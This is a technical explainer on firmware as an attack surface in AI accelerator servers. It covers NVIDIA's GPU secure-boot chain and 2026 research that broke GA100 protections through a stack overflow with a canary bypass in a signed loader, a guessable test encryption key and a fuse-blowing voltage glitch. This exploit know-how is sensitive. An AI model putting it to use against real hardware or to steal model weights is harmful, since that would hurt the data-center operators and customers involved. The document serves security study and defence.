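# GPU, network card and DPU firmware as an attack surface in accelerator servers

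## What firmware runs in an accelerator server, and what an attacker gains from it

Firmware is software that runs on a device's own processor rather than on the computer's main CPUs. Almost every computer contains some, for example in its drives and network card. Accelerator servers, which companies use to train and run large AI models, contain a great deal. It runs on the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic, the switch chips that link the GPUs, the network cards, the drives and the controller for remote management.

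The host consists of the CPUs and the operating system or hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer). Security software on the host can inspect the host's files and memory but mostly cannot see into the server's other processors. This matters more because many of those processors can read or write memory directly, and some keep their code in chips that reinstalling the operating system does not change. In an AI data center, an attacker usually wants a customer's data or the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and are all an attacker needs to copy to have it.

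### How devices reach memory

GPUs, network cards and drives connect to the CPUs over PCIe (Peripheral Component Interconnect Express), fast point-to-point links that often branch through switch chips. At start-up, the host assigns each device one or more ranges of addresses. When a CPU reads or writes an address in one of these ranges, the request goes to the device. A driver, the host software that controls a particular device, uses these ranges to set the device's registers or read its memory.

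A device can also read or write memory itself while the CPU does other work, which is called direct memory access (DMA). Fast devices depend on DMA because, for example, a network card could not run at its full link speed if it had to wait for a CPU to copy every packet.

The IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) is the hardware that restricts a device's access to the host's memory. It translates the addresses in the device's requests and blocks requests outside the memory the host has opened to that device. This protection depends on how well the host's software configures it. Even with a correct configuration, a device can still misuse memory it legitimately needs, such as the buffers where a network card puts incoming packets.

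Cloud providers often want several virtual machines to share one card. Many cards can appear on the PCIe bus as several separate devices, called virtual functions, and the hypervisor assigns one to each virtual machine as if it were a whole card. The virtual machine then drives the hardware directly, which is fast. But all the virtual functions share one chip, usually under one copy of the firmware, and that firmware helps isolate them from each other.

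Code signing is the main protection for firmware itself. The manufacturer computes a short digest of the firmware image and signs it with a private key. The device stores the matching public key, or a digest of it, where nobody can rewrite it, and rejects any image whose signature fails verification. A valid signature proves who approved the code, but the code may still have bugs. An old version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature, so the device will accept it unless it also enforces a minimum version (rollback protection).

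### The processors in one server

NVIDIA sells the DGX B300 as a finished server. The *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists firmware for 21 kinds of component, and NVIDIA's hardware overview gives the quantities for most of them: eight GPUs, two NVSwitch chips, eight ConnectX-8 network cards, two BlueField-3 cards, ten solid-state drives and, in the version for ordinary AC power, twelve power supplies. Two PCIe switches and the management controller bring the total to 45 devices, and a single GPU contains several processors.

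A GPU gets its firmware from the card's own flash memory and from the host's disk. The flash memory holds the video BIOS (VBIOS), an image that code inside the GPU reads to start various small controllers before the host has loaded a driver, as the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* page describes. The host's disk holds the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), a controller in recent NVIDIA GPUs that does much of the set-up and management work the driver used to do on the CPU. This firmware comes with the driver and is stored in an ordinary directory, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. At each start the driver copies the firmware image into memory, and the GPU checks its signature before running it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this sequence for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

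The GSP loses its copy of the firmware when the power is cut. An attacker who had taken over a running GSP would have to break in again after each power cycle, or leave something on the host's disk to do so, and reinstalling the host would remove that. A changed VBIOS would survive both the power cycle and the reinstall.

Many of the GPU's controllers belong to a family called Falcon, which NVIDIA uses for security, power and start-up tasks. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* page, a Falcon's DMA engine can transfer data to both system memory and the GPU's own memory. A protection unit inside the Falcon controls that access. The page describes GPUs up to the Ampere generation and says most of this should also hold for later ones. A B300 has 288 GB of its own memory, and model weights in use generally sit there unencrypted because the GPU has to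 compute on them.

The two NVSwitch chips connect the GPUs to one another over NVLink, which is separate from PCIe. An administrator updates their firmware through the management controller, and NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* gives one command that updates the NVSwitches and the VBIOS together. On the closely related B200, the new version takes effect only after a power cycle, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, so the image must be stored in non-volatile memory. A compromised NVSwitch could reach the traffic between GPUs, which can include parts of a model split across several GPUs.

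Each ConnectX-8 card also has flash memory. NVIDIA's command-line tool flint writes firmware images to the flash of its adapters. A simpler tool, mlxup, finds the cards in a server and offers newer firmware, according to NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 manual. Secure firmware update is available from the ConnectX-4 generation onward. According to NVIDIA's *mstflint* page, a card with this feature checks the signature on a new image whether it comes from the host, the network or a management controller, and blocks commands that write to arbitrary locations in the flash. The card reaches host memory by DMA. In the B300 it also connects directly to the GPUs over PCIe, so data can move between the network and GPU memory without passing through host memory.

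The BlueField-3 cards are data processing units (DPUs), network cards that are also computers. The DPU models that NVIDIA describes have 8 or 16 Arm cores, 32 GB of memory, a 128 GB solid-state drive and their own management controller. According to NVIDIA's *Updating Platform Firmware*, the network firmware is stored in a flash chip and the Arm cores' boot code in a separate storage chip. At start-up, code in read-only memory checks the boot code's key against a digest in eFuses, bits that a chip can set once and is never meant to unset. On the BlueField-3, NVIDIA requires signatures on everything from the boot code to the Linux kernel. An administrator can update the network firmware from the card's console or from the host. NVIDIA also supports updating both the network firmware and the boot code from the server's management controller. Like other network cards, a BlueField reads and writes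 host memory by DMA.

Drives keep firmware in numbered slots. The host sends an image, the drive checks that it is valid, and after a reset the drive runs it. nvme-cli's *nvme fw commit* page documents the command on Linux. The drive's maker largely decides what counts as valid. A drive fetches commands and data from host memory by DMA, and it handles everything the host stores on it. The B300's eight cache drives encrypt their own contents, which helps if somebody steals a drive but doesn't protect the data from the drive's own firmware, which receives it before it is encrypted.

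The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer for running the server remotely, even when the host is switched off. It also delivers much of the server's other firmware, and anyone with its network address, a user name and a password can send updates. NVIDIA's offensive security team examined a BMC firmware package common in data centers and found 18 vulnerabilities. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the team reports using the BMC to read and write the flash chip that holds the host's start-up firmware and settings. This gives an attacker a way into the host that doesn't rely on DMA.

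The remaining components that run firmware are easy to overlook. They include Broadcom PCIe switches, programmable logic chips, root-of-trust chips that check other firmware, and power supplies with three firmware images each. Most of these don't carry the server's data, but the PCIe switches carry traffic for other devices.

### Where an attacker starts

An attacker who can only send packets to the server has the fewest options. They cannot run an update tool, so they have to find a bug in the code that processes incoming traffic on a network card, a DPU or a BMC with a reachable port. One of the BMC flaws that NVIDIA describes was in the login code and let the team run its own program without a password. Operators can reduce this risk considerably by putting management ports on a separate network, but they cannot do this for the cards that carry the server's main traffic.

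A tenant is a customer or workload that shares hardware with others who do not trust it. It starts from inside a virtual machine, and what it can attempt depends on how the provider divides the GPU. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) compares three NVIDIA methods. Virtual GPUs have separate address spaces, and Multi-Instance GPU gives each slice its own compute cores, memory and cache. Multi-Process Service runs several programs on one GPU without separate address spaces, so it is unsuitable for tenants who distrust each other. A tenant with a slice can send malformed commands to try to disrupt firmware that also serves other tenants. A tenant with a whole GPU has more control over the device and can try to leave something behind for the next customer.

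Administrators on the host, or malware with their privileges, don't need a bug to begin an attack, because they have the official update tools. They can try to install an altered image, or an old signed one with a known flaw. Customers who rent an entire server without a hypervisor start with the same access. Firmware ordinarily gives these attackers little new access, since the host already controls its own memory and, as Gu and colleagues note, can freely read and change a GPU's registers and memory over PCIe. Their reason to alter firmware is to stay on the server and avoid detection.

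Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory against the host and blocks the host from most of the GPU, so customers need not trust the provider's administrators. Gu and colleagues tested how much of the GPU is blocked by reading the whole 16 MB register window of an H100, which took about 4.2 million reads. With the protection on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned a value, and NVIDIA publishes no specification that explains them all. Firmware is one of the few ways an administrator can still reach the data, so the study's threat model includes attackers who flash the VBIOS.

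Supply-chain attackers act before the owner first switches the server on, or later through the update channel. They can target many companies. The inventory in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* includes drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia, power supplies from Delta and signal-boosting chips from Astera Labs. Somebody in a factory, a warehouse or a repair shop could rewrite a device's flash, but the new firmware would still have to pass the signature check at start-up if the device has one. An attacker with access to the manufacturer's signing key could sign a malicious image that passes this check. This is probably the strongest of the five positions and the hardest to obtain.

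An attacker with physical access can swap cards, listen in on PCIe links or write to a flash chip with an external programmer. Writing the chip directly bypasses a device's refusal to accept unsigned updates, but not a check at start-up. To get past that check, the attacker can use fault injection, which means disturbing a chip at the right moment so that it makes a mistake, such as skipping a comparison. The methods that Wang and Oswald survey range from brief disturbances of the voltage or clock, which leave the package intact, to lasers and microscopic probes, which require opening it. Opening a modern GPU carries a high risk of destroying it.

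### What a firmware compromise gains

The gain people usually think of is persistence. An operator who suspects a break-in normally wipes the disks and reinstalls the host, but malicious code in a card's flash survives that. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs also keep settings such as confidential computing mode in a separate store, the InfoROM, and apply them at later starts, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* page. A harmful setting could therefore survive a reinstallation too, so an attacker may not even need malicious code.

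Host tools are also poor at finding such changes. An antivirus program cannot scan a network card's internal memory, and a drive reports its own firmware version, so compromised firmware can return the expected number. A BlueField is a partial exception because, although host tools can inspect little of it, the operator can log in to its operating system and run monitoring there.

An attacker who controls a device can reach data through direct memory access, which lets the device copy or alter memory without running any program on the host. The table assumes the attacker has already got past any signature check. The IOMMU can restrict the access described in every entry that mentions host memory.

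| Firmware | Survives reinstalling the host | Hidden from host tools | Memory within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, VBIOS | Yes, in the card's flash | Mostly | Host and GPU memory, through the controllers it starts |
| GPU, GSP firmware | No, the driver loads it afresh | The file is visible, the running copy is not | GPU and host memory |
| NVSwitch | Yes | Mostly | Traffic between GPUs |
| ConnectX-8 | Yes, in the card's flash | Mostly | Host memory and, over PCIe, GPU memory |
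| BlueField-3 | Yes, in flash and on its own drives | Yes, though the operator can log in to the card | Host memory |
| Drives | Yes, in slots on the drive | Mostly | Host memory and all stored data |
| BMC | Yes | Mostly | The host's start-up firmware, through its flash chip |

Network cards and DPUs each offer all three gains and are also exposed to the network. On a GPU, the gains are split between components. The GSP is close to the weights but loses its contents when the power goes off. The VBIOS persists, but it runs mostly before any weights reach the card. To get both persistence and access to the weights, an attacker would need the VBIOS to weaken a controller that keeps running afterward, which the GPU's start-up checks are largely designed to prevent.

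## How a GPU checks its firmware at start-up

An NVIDIA GPU checks its firmware in stages. Code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture, checks the first program, that program checks the next, and so on. Engineers call the read-only code the root of trust and the sequence a chain of trust. These checks must work even when an attacker controls the host, because most of the firmware passes through the host's memory and the driver triggers many of the steps.

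Much of the public knowledge about this chain comes from drivers. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Linux kernel modules, but the code inside the GPU remains closed. NVIDIA engineers also work on Nova, a newer driver that is part of the Linux kernel. Nova's documentation covers the Ampere generation of GPUs, which includes the A100, and the later Hopper and Blackwell generations. Its example for Ampere is the GA102 chip. The A100 contains a different chip, the GA100, so some details may differ.

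### The three privilege levels

The small Falcon controllers inside the GPU run code at one of three privilege levels. The table follows the Linux kernel documentation for Ampere.

| Mode | Who checks the code | What the code may do |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-secure (level 3) | The Falcon's boot ROM | Reach nearly everything on the chip, set up protected memory, and load code onto other Falcons |
| Light-secure (level 2) | Code already running in heavy-secure mode | Do most of the GPU's routine management, with fewer privileges |
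| Non-secure (level 0) | Typically heavy-secure code | Run without special privileges |

The boot ROM is the read-only code at the root of the chain. In *Je Ne Sais Quoi*, hexkyz and SciresM (2021) worked out how it checks a program on an older Falcon, the one in the Nintendo Switch's main chip. The host loads the program into the Falcon, marks it as secure and supplies a signature. When the Falcon tries to run the program, the hardware switches to the boot ROM, which cuts off the host's access to the Falcon's memory and then checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the program runs in heavy-secure mode and the host still cannot access that memory. Cutting off access before the check prevents the host from presenting a genuine program and then swapping it for another.

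Ampere uses a different signature scheme, but the steps follow a similar order. The driver gives the Falcon the address of a program in system memory, the Falcon's DMA engine copies the program into the Falcon's own memory, and the boot ROM checks the copy. Changes the host makes to the original afterward don't affect the copy.

The two accounts differ on non-secure mode. On the Switch's Falcon, the host can start non-secure code without any check. On Ampere, non-secure code is typically signed too, and heavy-secure code loads it. Non-secure code has few privileges, which limits how much this difference matters.

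### What the VBIOS contains

The first heavy-secure program comes from the VBIOS in the card's flash memory. On the GA102, the VBIOS consists of four consecutive images. The first is a standard PCI BIOS image, which also holds NVIDIA's tables. The second contains a small display driver for the computer's start-up firmware. The last two are of type FwSec (firmware security), and the fourth holds the programs for the GPU's controllers. The Linux kernel documentation doesn't explain why there are two FwSec images, and the kernel's developers apparently don't know of a reason.

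FWSEC, the most important of these programs, runs in heavy-secure mode, checks other firmware after a reset and loads it onto other controllers. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, one or more 3,072-bit RSA signatures sit directly in front of FWSEC's code. The same page shows no signatures on the tables in the first image. NVIDIA's flashing process applies a separate signature check to a new VBIOS image before installing it.

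The driver has to find FWSEC because it needs to run the program a second time, after the GPU has started. The GPU exposes the VBIOS through one of its PCIe address ranges, so the driver can read it without accessing the flash chip. The driver searches the first VBIOS image for a table of contents, where one entry points to a second table that lists the controller programs by number. The FWSEC entry in the second table points to a short description that gives the size and position of the program's code, data and signatures. These positions don't account for the display driver's image, which is stored between the first image and FWSEC, so the driver has to correct for it.

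This search happens on the host, so an attacker who controls the host can make the driver pick any program. That doesn't get the program into heavy-secure mode, because the boot ROM does its own check.

### From reset to a running GSP on Ampere

FWSEC first runs before the host loads a driver. It runs on the GSP and loads an initialization program called devinit onto the power management controller in light-secure mode. After devinit finishes, FWSEC clears the GPU's memory so that its error correction starts from a known state.

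The driver then starts the GSP's main firmware in four steps:

1. The driver runs FWSEC on the GSP again, this time with a command that reserves part of the GPU's memory. This is the write-protected region, WPR2 in the drivers. FWSEC also puts power-management data there.
2. The driver loads a program called Booter onto SEC2, a Falcon that NVIDIA uses for security tasks. SEC2's boot ROM checks Booter's signature and starts it in heavy-secure mode.
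3. Booter loads a small bootloader onto the GSP, and the bootloader checks and loads the main GSP firmware, GSP-RM.
4. GSP-RM starts in light-secure mode and takes over management of the GPU.

*Process and prepare more firmwares to boot GSP* (Courbot, 2025), an NVIDIA engineer's introduction to a set of changes to Nova, is the source for the bootloader in step 3. The kernel documentation describes Booter as checking GSP-RM directly, which is probably the same process in less detail. The older Turing and newer Ada generations also start through SEC2, according to a reviewer of the Nova changes.

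After step 4, SEC2 still needs its own light-secure program for normal operation. The CPU cannot load light-secure code, Booter has finished, and GSP-RM is itself only light-secure, so it cannot load the program either. NVIDIA's solution is to interrupt the GSP so that the driver can load another heavy-secure program onto it. That program loads SEC2's firmware, and the GSP then goes back to running GSP-RM. This shows how strictly the hardware separates the security levels, and it means that the GPU must accept several different heavy-secure programs during an ordinary start.

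### Why the GPU needs a protected region

GSP-RM is too large for the GSP's internal memory, so it runs from the GPU's main memory. Outside confidential computing mode, the host can read and write that memory over PCIe. Without further protection, an attacker on the host could overwrite GSP-RM after the bootloader had checked it.

The write-protected region prevents this. According to the Linux kernel documentation, only heavy-secure code can access the region once FWSEC has set it up. That is probably a simplification, because in a later version of one of the Nova changes, the driver places GSP-RM and its working memory inside the region. GSP-RM is light-secure, so the hardware must give it some access too. The host's CPUs have no access, which is what matters for security.

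The driver can't remove the region directly either. When the Linux kernel shuts the GPU down, it first uses FWSEC to reset the GSP. If the region still exists, the driver loads the Booter unloader, a second heavy-secure program, onto SEC2 to remove it.

### The shorter chain on Hopper and Blackwell

In NVIDIA GPUs from Hopper onward, a dedicated controller called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) handles the first steps of start-up. It has its own boot ROM and starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host.

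Some boards also have a security chip outside the GPU, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736. An NVIDIA employee explained its role in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* The external chip starts first, reads the flash memory, checks the FSP's firmware and loads it. The FSP's boot ROM then checks the firmware again. NVIDIA could have relied on the FSP alone, but the external chip already controls updates to the flash, so it made sense to have it check the contents too.

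The FSP is already running when the driver loads. The driver sends it a single message containing the location of a program called GSP-FMC in system memory, a hash of that program, a public key and a signature. The message also contains the location of a reserved memory region and the start-up settings for the GSP. The FSP copies GSP-FMC out of system memory, checks the copy and starts it. GSP-FMC then copies GSP-RM into the GPU's memory, checks that copy and starts it. The Linux kernel documentation expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller". Gu and colleagues expand it as "First Mutable Code", which fits better because GSP-FMC is the first program in the GSP's chain that NVIDIA can still change after making the chip.

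Because the driver supplies the public key, an attacker who controls the driver could sign a malicious program with their own key and send both. The check prevents this only if the FSP also compares the key with a value it already trusts, such as a digest in the chip's fuses. NVIDIA almost certainly makes this comparison, but the kernel documentation mentions only the check against the key and hash in the message.

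The driver now does much less, since it no longer has to extract FWSEC from the VBIOS, run Booter or switch the GSP between programs. This probably improves security as well as convenience, because an attacker can look for bugs in each heavy-secure program that the host can start on Ampere.

### What NVIDIA has documented and what researchers inferred

The evidence is good for the steps that a driver can observe. The kernel documentation describes each field of the message to the FSP, and anyone can compare that description with the driver's source code. The main source for the order of the whole chain is the forum thread, where the NVIDIA employee gave it as roughly the external chip, the FSP, the GSP and then SEC2.

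What happens after GSP-RM starts is less clear. Gu and colleagues studied an H100 by adding logging to NVIDIA's open kernel module and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They could follow the start of the GSP but not how it starts SEC2, since that exchange stays inside the chip. They also found NVIDIA's material inconsistent. In a 2023 talk, the FSP switches on confidential computing, while in the patents SEC2 does. When a developer asked about SEC2 in another thread, *About CE and SEC2*, the reply was that NVIDIA does not document it further.

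The sources also conflict about Blackwell. According to the kernel documentation, SEC2 plays no part in starting the GSP on Hopper or Blackwell. Gu and colleagues concluded from NVIDIA's driver code that, from Blackwell onward, SEC2 can start the GSP in place of the FSP. A user's fault report, *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, supports their conclusion for at least one chip. It includes a log from a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with a Blackwell GPU, in which the driver repeatedly timed out while waiting for SEC2's secure boot. Most likely, different Blackwell chips start in different ways and the kernel documentation describes only some of them.

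Which controller does which job matters little to someone defending a server, as long as every controller is inside the GPU and starts from checked code. The gaps matter more to anyone who wants to audit the chain, because they have to rely on NVIDIA's claims about the last part of it.

### AMD's Instinct GPUs

AMD's Instinct accelerators use one secure processor, the PSP (Platform Security Processor), to check firmware. It starts from its own read-only memory. AMD's Linux driver gives it a small secure operating system to check and run, then passes it firmware for the GPU's other controllers, such as those that schedule work and manage power. The PSP checks and loads each image. This is closer to Hopper's design than to Ampere's, since one processor controls the process from the start and the driver mainly delivers files. Like NVIDIA, AMD publishes source code for the driver but not for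 the secure processor's firmware.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that NVIDIA approved the code, which stops many attacks. For example, someone with full control of the host can edit the GSP firmware on disk, but the GPU will not run the edited version.

The signature does not cover the data the program reads at run time, and much of that data comes from the host. On Ampere, the driver chooses where FWSEC should place the protected region. On Hopper, it supplies the GSP's start-up settings and the sizes of the memory areas that GSP-FMC will set up. NVIDIA can't sign these values in advance because they differ between machines. Each signed program therefore has to check its own input, and a mistake in those checks can let an attacker take over the program without forging a signature. KOCPC reports that Jon Pry of Arizona State University broke into a Falcon in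 June 2026 without using the signing keys.

Such a bug is serious in GSP-RM and worse in heavy-secure code. An attacker who takes over GSP-RM controls the GPU's main management firmware but is still confined to light-secure mode. Heavy-secure code checks the signatures of everything below it, so an attacker who takes over any heavy-secure program that the GPU still accepts can skip the check and load whatever they like onto the other Falcons.

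A GPU can accept an old version of Booter with a known vulnerability, but Ampere has a mechanism that can prevent this. A firmware file can contain several signatures. Before loading Booter, the driver reads a version number from the chip's fuses and inserts the signature that matches it. If NVIDIA raises that number, the GPU can reject files that lack a newer signature, but this protects a GPU only after somebody has changed its fuses.

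The boot ROM checks a program only when the program loads, and the result stays inside the GPU. A customer who wants to know what firmware a rented GPU is running therefore needs attestation, a signed report from the device.

### RISC-V cores and the SPARK language

Signatures cannot catch bugs, so NVIDIA has also tried to reduce the number of bugs in the code it signs. In 2016 it began replacing its Falcon controllers with ones based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can use (RISC-V International, *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024*, 2025). By 2025 each of its chipsets contained 10 to 40 RISC-V cores, according to the abstract of *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

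Ampere GPUs were made during the move from Falcon to RISC-V controllers. Their GSP can run code for both, so it runs FWSEC as a Falcon and then GSP-RM on a RISC-V core. On the H100, the FSP, GSP and SEC2 are all RISC-V controllers, although some are still named "Falcon" in the drivers.

NVIDIA added protections when it changed the instruction set, since a new instruction set does not make firmware safer by itself. Bristol's *Proving Safety at Scale* summarizes these protections from a talk by two NVIDIA engineers, Adam Zabrocki and Marko Mitic. One is a separation kernel, a small program that keeps other programs on the same controller apart. Another is a hardware unit that limits which memory a controller's DMA engine can reach. With these in place, a bug in one part of the firmware doesn't automatically give an attacker access to the rest.

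NVIDIA also writes some of its most critical firmware in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language. The programmer states what must be true before and after each piece of code runs, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets those conditions for every possible input. Suppose a program copies a message from the host into a fixed-size buffer. A tester can try many message lengths and still miss one that overflows the buffer, but the SPARK tool accepts the code only if it can prove that no length will. SPARK therefore directly addresses the main weakness of code signing, which is that a mistake like this in a signed program can let unsigned input take control of it.

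The public evidence comes mostly from AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools and has an interest in the result. Its case study reports that NVIDIA uses SPARK to show that its most critical components have no run-time errors. For root-of-trust code, NVIDIA also proves that the program matches its specification. AdaCore's material does not give the share of NVIDIA's firmware written in SPARK. Mitic argued in the talk that a company can adopt SPARK piece by piece.

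The boundaries between SPARK and C code are important because the proof tool can verify that SPARK code calls a C function correctly, but NVIDIA has to test what the function does. A proof also depends on the specification, which people write and can get wrong. It also assumes that the processor executes each instruction correctly, so fault injection can defeat code that has no bugs.

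## How researchers broke the firmware protections of the A100's chip in 2026

In 2026, researchers broke protections of the GA100, the chip inside NVIDIA's A100 accelerator, in three published works. Two exploited a memory bug in code that NVIDIA had signed, and the third used fault injection. The researchers wanted more performance from a cheap mining card and were not trying to steal data, but to get it they had to defeat the protections on the GPU's most privileged firmware and its fuses.

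### One chip, two products

NVIDIA sells the GA100 in almost 20 versions. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) explains that every die starts with 128 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the arithmetic, and shares a package with four to six stacks of memory. NVIDIA then blows eFuses to disable defective parts and any working parts it wants to leave out of a particular product. A production A100 has 108 active SMs.

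The CMP 170HX, a 2021 card for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is one of the most restricted versions of the A100's chip. Its owner can use only 8 or 10 GB of memory, although the package contains several times as much. NVIDIA also slowed the card's arithmetic and PCIe link and disabled NVLink. When Ethereum stopped relying on mining, the card's price fell from about $5,000 new to $400–500 used, according to KOCPC's *Best-value modded AI card appears!* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site. Researchers could then buy the chip cheaply enough to risk destroying it.

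### A memory bug in the signed loader

Jon Pry's paper *A Canary in the Crypto Mine* came out in June 2026. According to KOCPC, Pry's team attacked a loader that NVIDIA had signed to run in heavy-secure mode on a Falcon. The loader checks signatures on light-secure code, so it is probably Booter, the program that starts the GSP on Ampere.

Before checking a signature, the loader uses DMA to copy it from the host into a fixed-size buffer in the Falcon's own memory. The host sets the length of the copy in a field, and the loader never checks whether that length fits the buffer. An attacker can supply a signature that is too long, and the excess overwrites whatever is stored after the buffer.

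The overwritten data includes a return address, the place in the code where the processor continues when the current function ends, so whoever overwrites it controls what the Falcon runs next. Compilers have a standard defense against this called a stack guard or canary. The program puts a value in front of the return address and keeps a reference copy elsewhere. Just before the function ends, the program compares the two and stops if they differ, because an overflow that reached the return address would normally have changed the value in front of it too.

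NVIDIA's loader guarded its stack with a canary, but stored the canary's reference copy at the end of the program's data, where the same overflow could reach it. Many computers can make such a value read-only or put an inaccessible block of memory in front of it, but the Falcon's data memory supports neither protection. The team wrote one repeated value over the canary, the reference copy and the return address. The canary and its copy matched, so the check passed, and the Falcon continued from the address the team had supplied.

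Attackers usually develop an exploit like this by trial and error, watching what the program does in memory. Heavy-secure mode is meant to make that difficult by blocking outside access to the Falcon's memory. But the loader has no interrupts, parallel tasks or dynamic memory allocation, so it behaves the same way on every run. The team built a simulator that reproduced each processor cycle, ran the loader in it, and worked out the memory layout when the overflow occurs.

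Once the researchers had heavy-secure privileges, they changed the masks that control what can write to protected registers. The host could then write over PCIe to a set of registers that override the fuse values, which let it change the card's memory configuration, clock and link speed.

The researchers exploited a bug in a genuine, unmodified NVIDIA program that the boot ROM had correctly verified. They needed no signing key or debug connection, and they did not have to open the hardware. One signed program with such a bug is enough for an attacker to bypass signing altogether.

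The missing length check is a basic mistake, but the tools programmers use to find such mistakes can easily miss it. Static analysis tools look for risky copies in processor instructions and calls to standard library functions. A DMA transfer appears in the code as a few writes to hardware registers, which don't look like a memory copy. Pry therefore recommends that buyers assessing a GPU for multi-tenant use ask the vendor for a security analysis that covers DMA.

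Even with heavy-secure access, the team could not raise the PCIe link above its second generation. A separate lock, apparently based on which part of the chip sends a request, blocked changes to the memory's mode registers and on-die error correction. Pry says he found no way past these limits but leaves open whether one exists.

Falcon had attracted researchers for years. One reason, according to vbe0201's *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret*, is that some versions have encryption hardware and use it to reserve certain registers for signed code. hexkyz and SciresM started work on the Nintendo Switch's Falcon in 2018. In 2023, TechPowerUp reported that two tools could bypass the VBIOS signature check on NVIDIA cards up to the RTX 20 series. Pry's work is more relevant to accelerator servers because it concerns a data-center chip and reaches Falcon's highest privilege level through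 software alone.

### How test firmware exposed the code

NVIDIA encrypts much of its Falcon firmware, so a researcher looking for bugs first has to find a way to read it. Petri Krohn explained one way to do this at a conference in Darmstadt, Germany, in September 2026. According to *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), NVIDIA ships two versions of every program for the GA100, one for production and one for testing, and each has its own encryption and signing keys.

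The Falcon code in the VBIOS was encrypted with AES, a strong cipher, in a weak mode called ECB. ECB encrypts each 16-byte block separately, so identical blocks of code produce identical encrypted blocks. The programs ended with zeros as padding, which showed up as a repeating pattern in the test versions. Krohn's group therefore had an encrypted block and knew what it contained, which let them test guesses at the AES key but not calculate it. NVIDIA had chosen a test key with an obvious pattern, and the group soon found the key.

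A stronger encryption mode would have hidden the repetition, but it would not have protected a guessable key. Anyone who suspected that the programs ended in zeros could still have tried likely keys until one decrypted the ending to zeros.

The key let the group decrypt the test firmware but not sign new firmware for a retail card, so they still needed a bug in a program that the card would accept. They found one in the loading part of Booter, where an overflow let them chain together short pieces of code already in the program. This technique, called return-oriented programming, lets an attacker begin without supplying any new code. The test and production versions were presumably similar enough for one to serve as a guide to the other.

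Krohn's description of the flaw fits KOCPC's account of the one Pry exploited, so the two groups probably used the same bug. Krohn reports 64 GB of usable memory and 200 TFLOPS (trillion arithmetic operations per second) on the unlocked card. Owners could already unlock memory without understanding Falcon. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* had reported on CMP Unlocker, a software tool that raised the 8 GB card to 64 GB and the 10 GB card to 40 GB.

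### A voltage glitch that lets an attacker blow fuses

On November 10, 2026, Kate published an attack that needs physical access but can change the fuses themselves. A small circuit board briefly disturbs the chip's supply voltage during start-up. If the disturbance is just right, the fuse controller misreads its protection settings and accepts commands to blow fuses that NVIDIA had locked. The board costs about $8 to $10, according to HotHardware's *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (2026).

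Finding a disturbance that works takes one to 48 hours, depending on the individual chip, according to SecurityLab's *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA* (2026), a Russian news report. An attacker also has to modify the board's power connections and restart the card many times. A mistake can destroy the card.

Nobody can practically restore a blown fuse, so Kate argues that a secure design should make every blown fuse add a restriction. An attacker who blew fuses could then only lock the chip down further. On the GA100, however, some blown fuses relax restrictions. If blowing a fuse turns on a feature, for example, anyone who can blow that fuse can enable the feature permanently.

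Kate used this to enable between 120 and 126 SMs, depending on how many worked on each die. She also found 80 GB of working memory on nine of the ten 8 GB cards she examined and 64 GB on the other. SecurityLab reports that she linked two of the converted cards over NVLink, which required further changes to the board and bypassing a firmware check.

In Kate's own test of 16-bit arithmetic, a converted card reached 85.9 TFLOPS, 18 percent more than the 72.5 of a retail A100. Most of the gain probably comes from the card's 124 active SMs, about 15 percent more than an A100 has. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the claim that the card beats an A100 rests on a single benchmark.

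The press's performance figures for Pry's earlier attack are harder to believe. KOCPC reports that 32-bit arithmetic rose from 0.39 to 94 TFLOPS and calls this a 31-fold gain, but it would be about 240-fold. Kate measured only 22.8 TFLOPS for 32-bit arithmetic on a card with more of its SMs unlocked, so the 94 TFLOPS figure is probably for something else.

### Whether firmware or fuses imposed the limits

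The sources disagree about what limited the mining card. Krohn's group flashed several versions of the card's VBIOS onto an engineering sample of the A100 and concluded that the VBIOS, rather than fuses or defects, imposed the limits on memory and computing power. Tom's Hardware also says that NVIDIA disabled the memory through firmware. Kate and KOCPC point to fuses.

Most likely the fuses store many of the limits and the firmware enforces them. According to KOCPC, heavy-secure firmware reads the fuses and applies the restrictions, which is why Pry's team could lift many of the restrictions without changing a fuse. Krohn's experiment is good evidence that the VBIOS contributes to the limits, but weaker evidence that the fuses don't, because an engineering sample probably has different fuse settings from a retail mining card.

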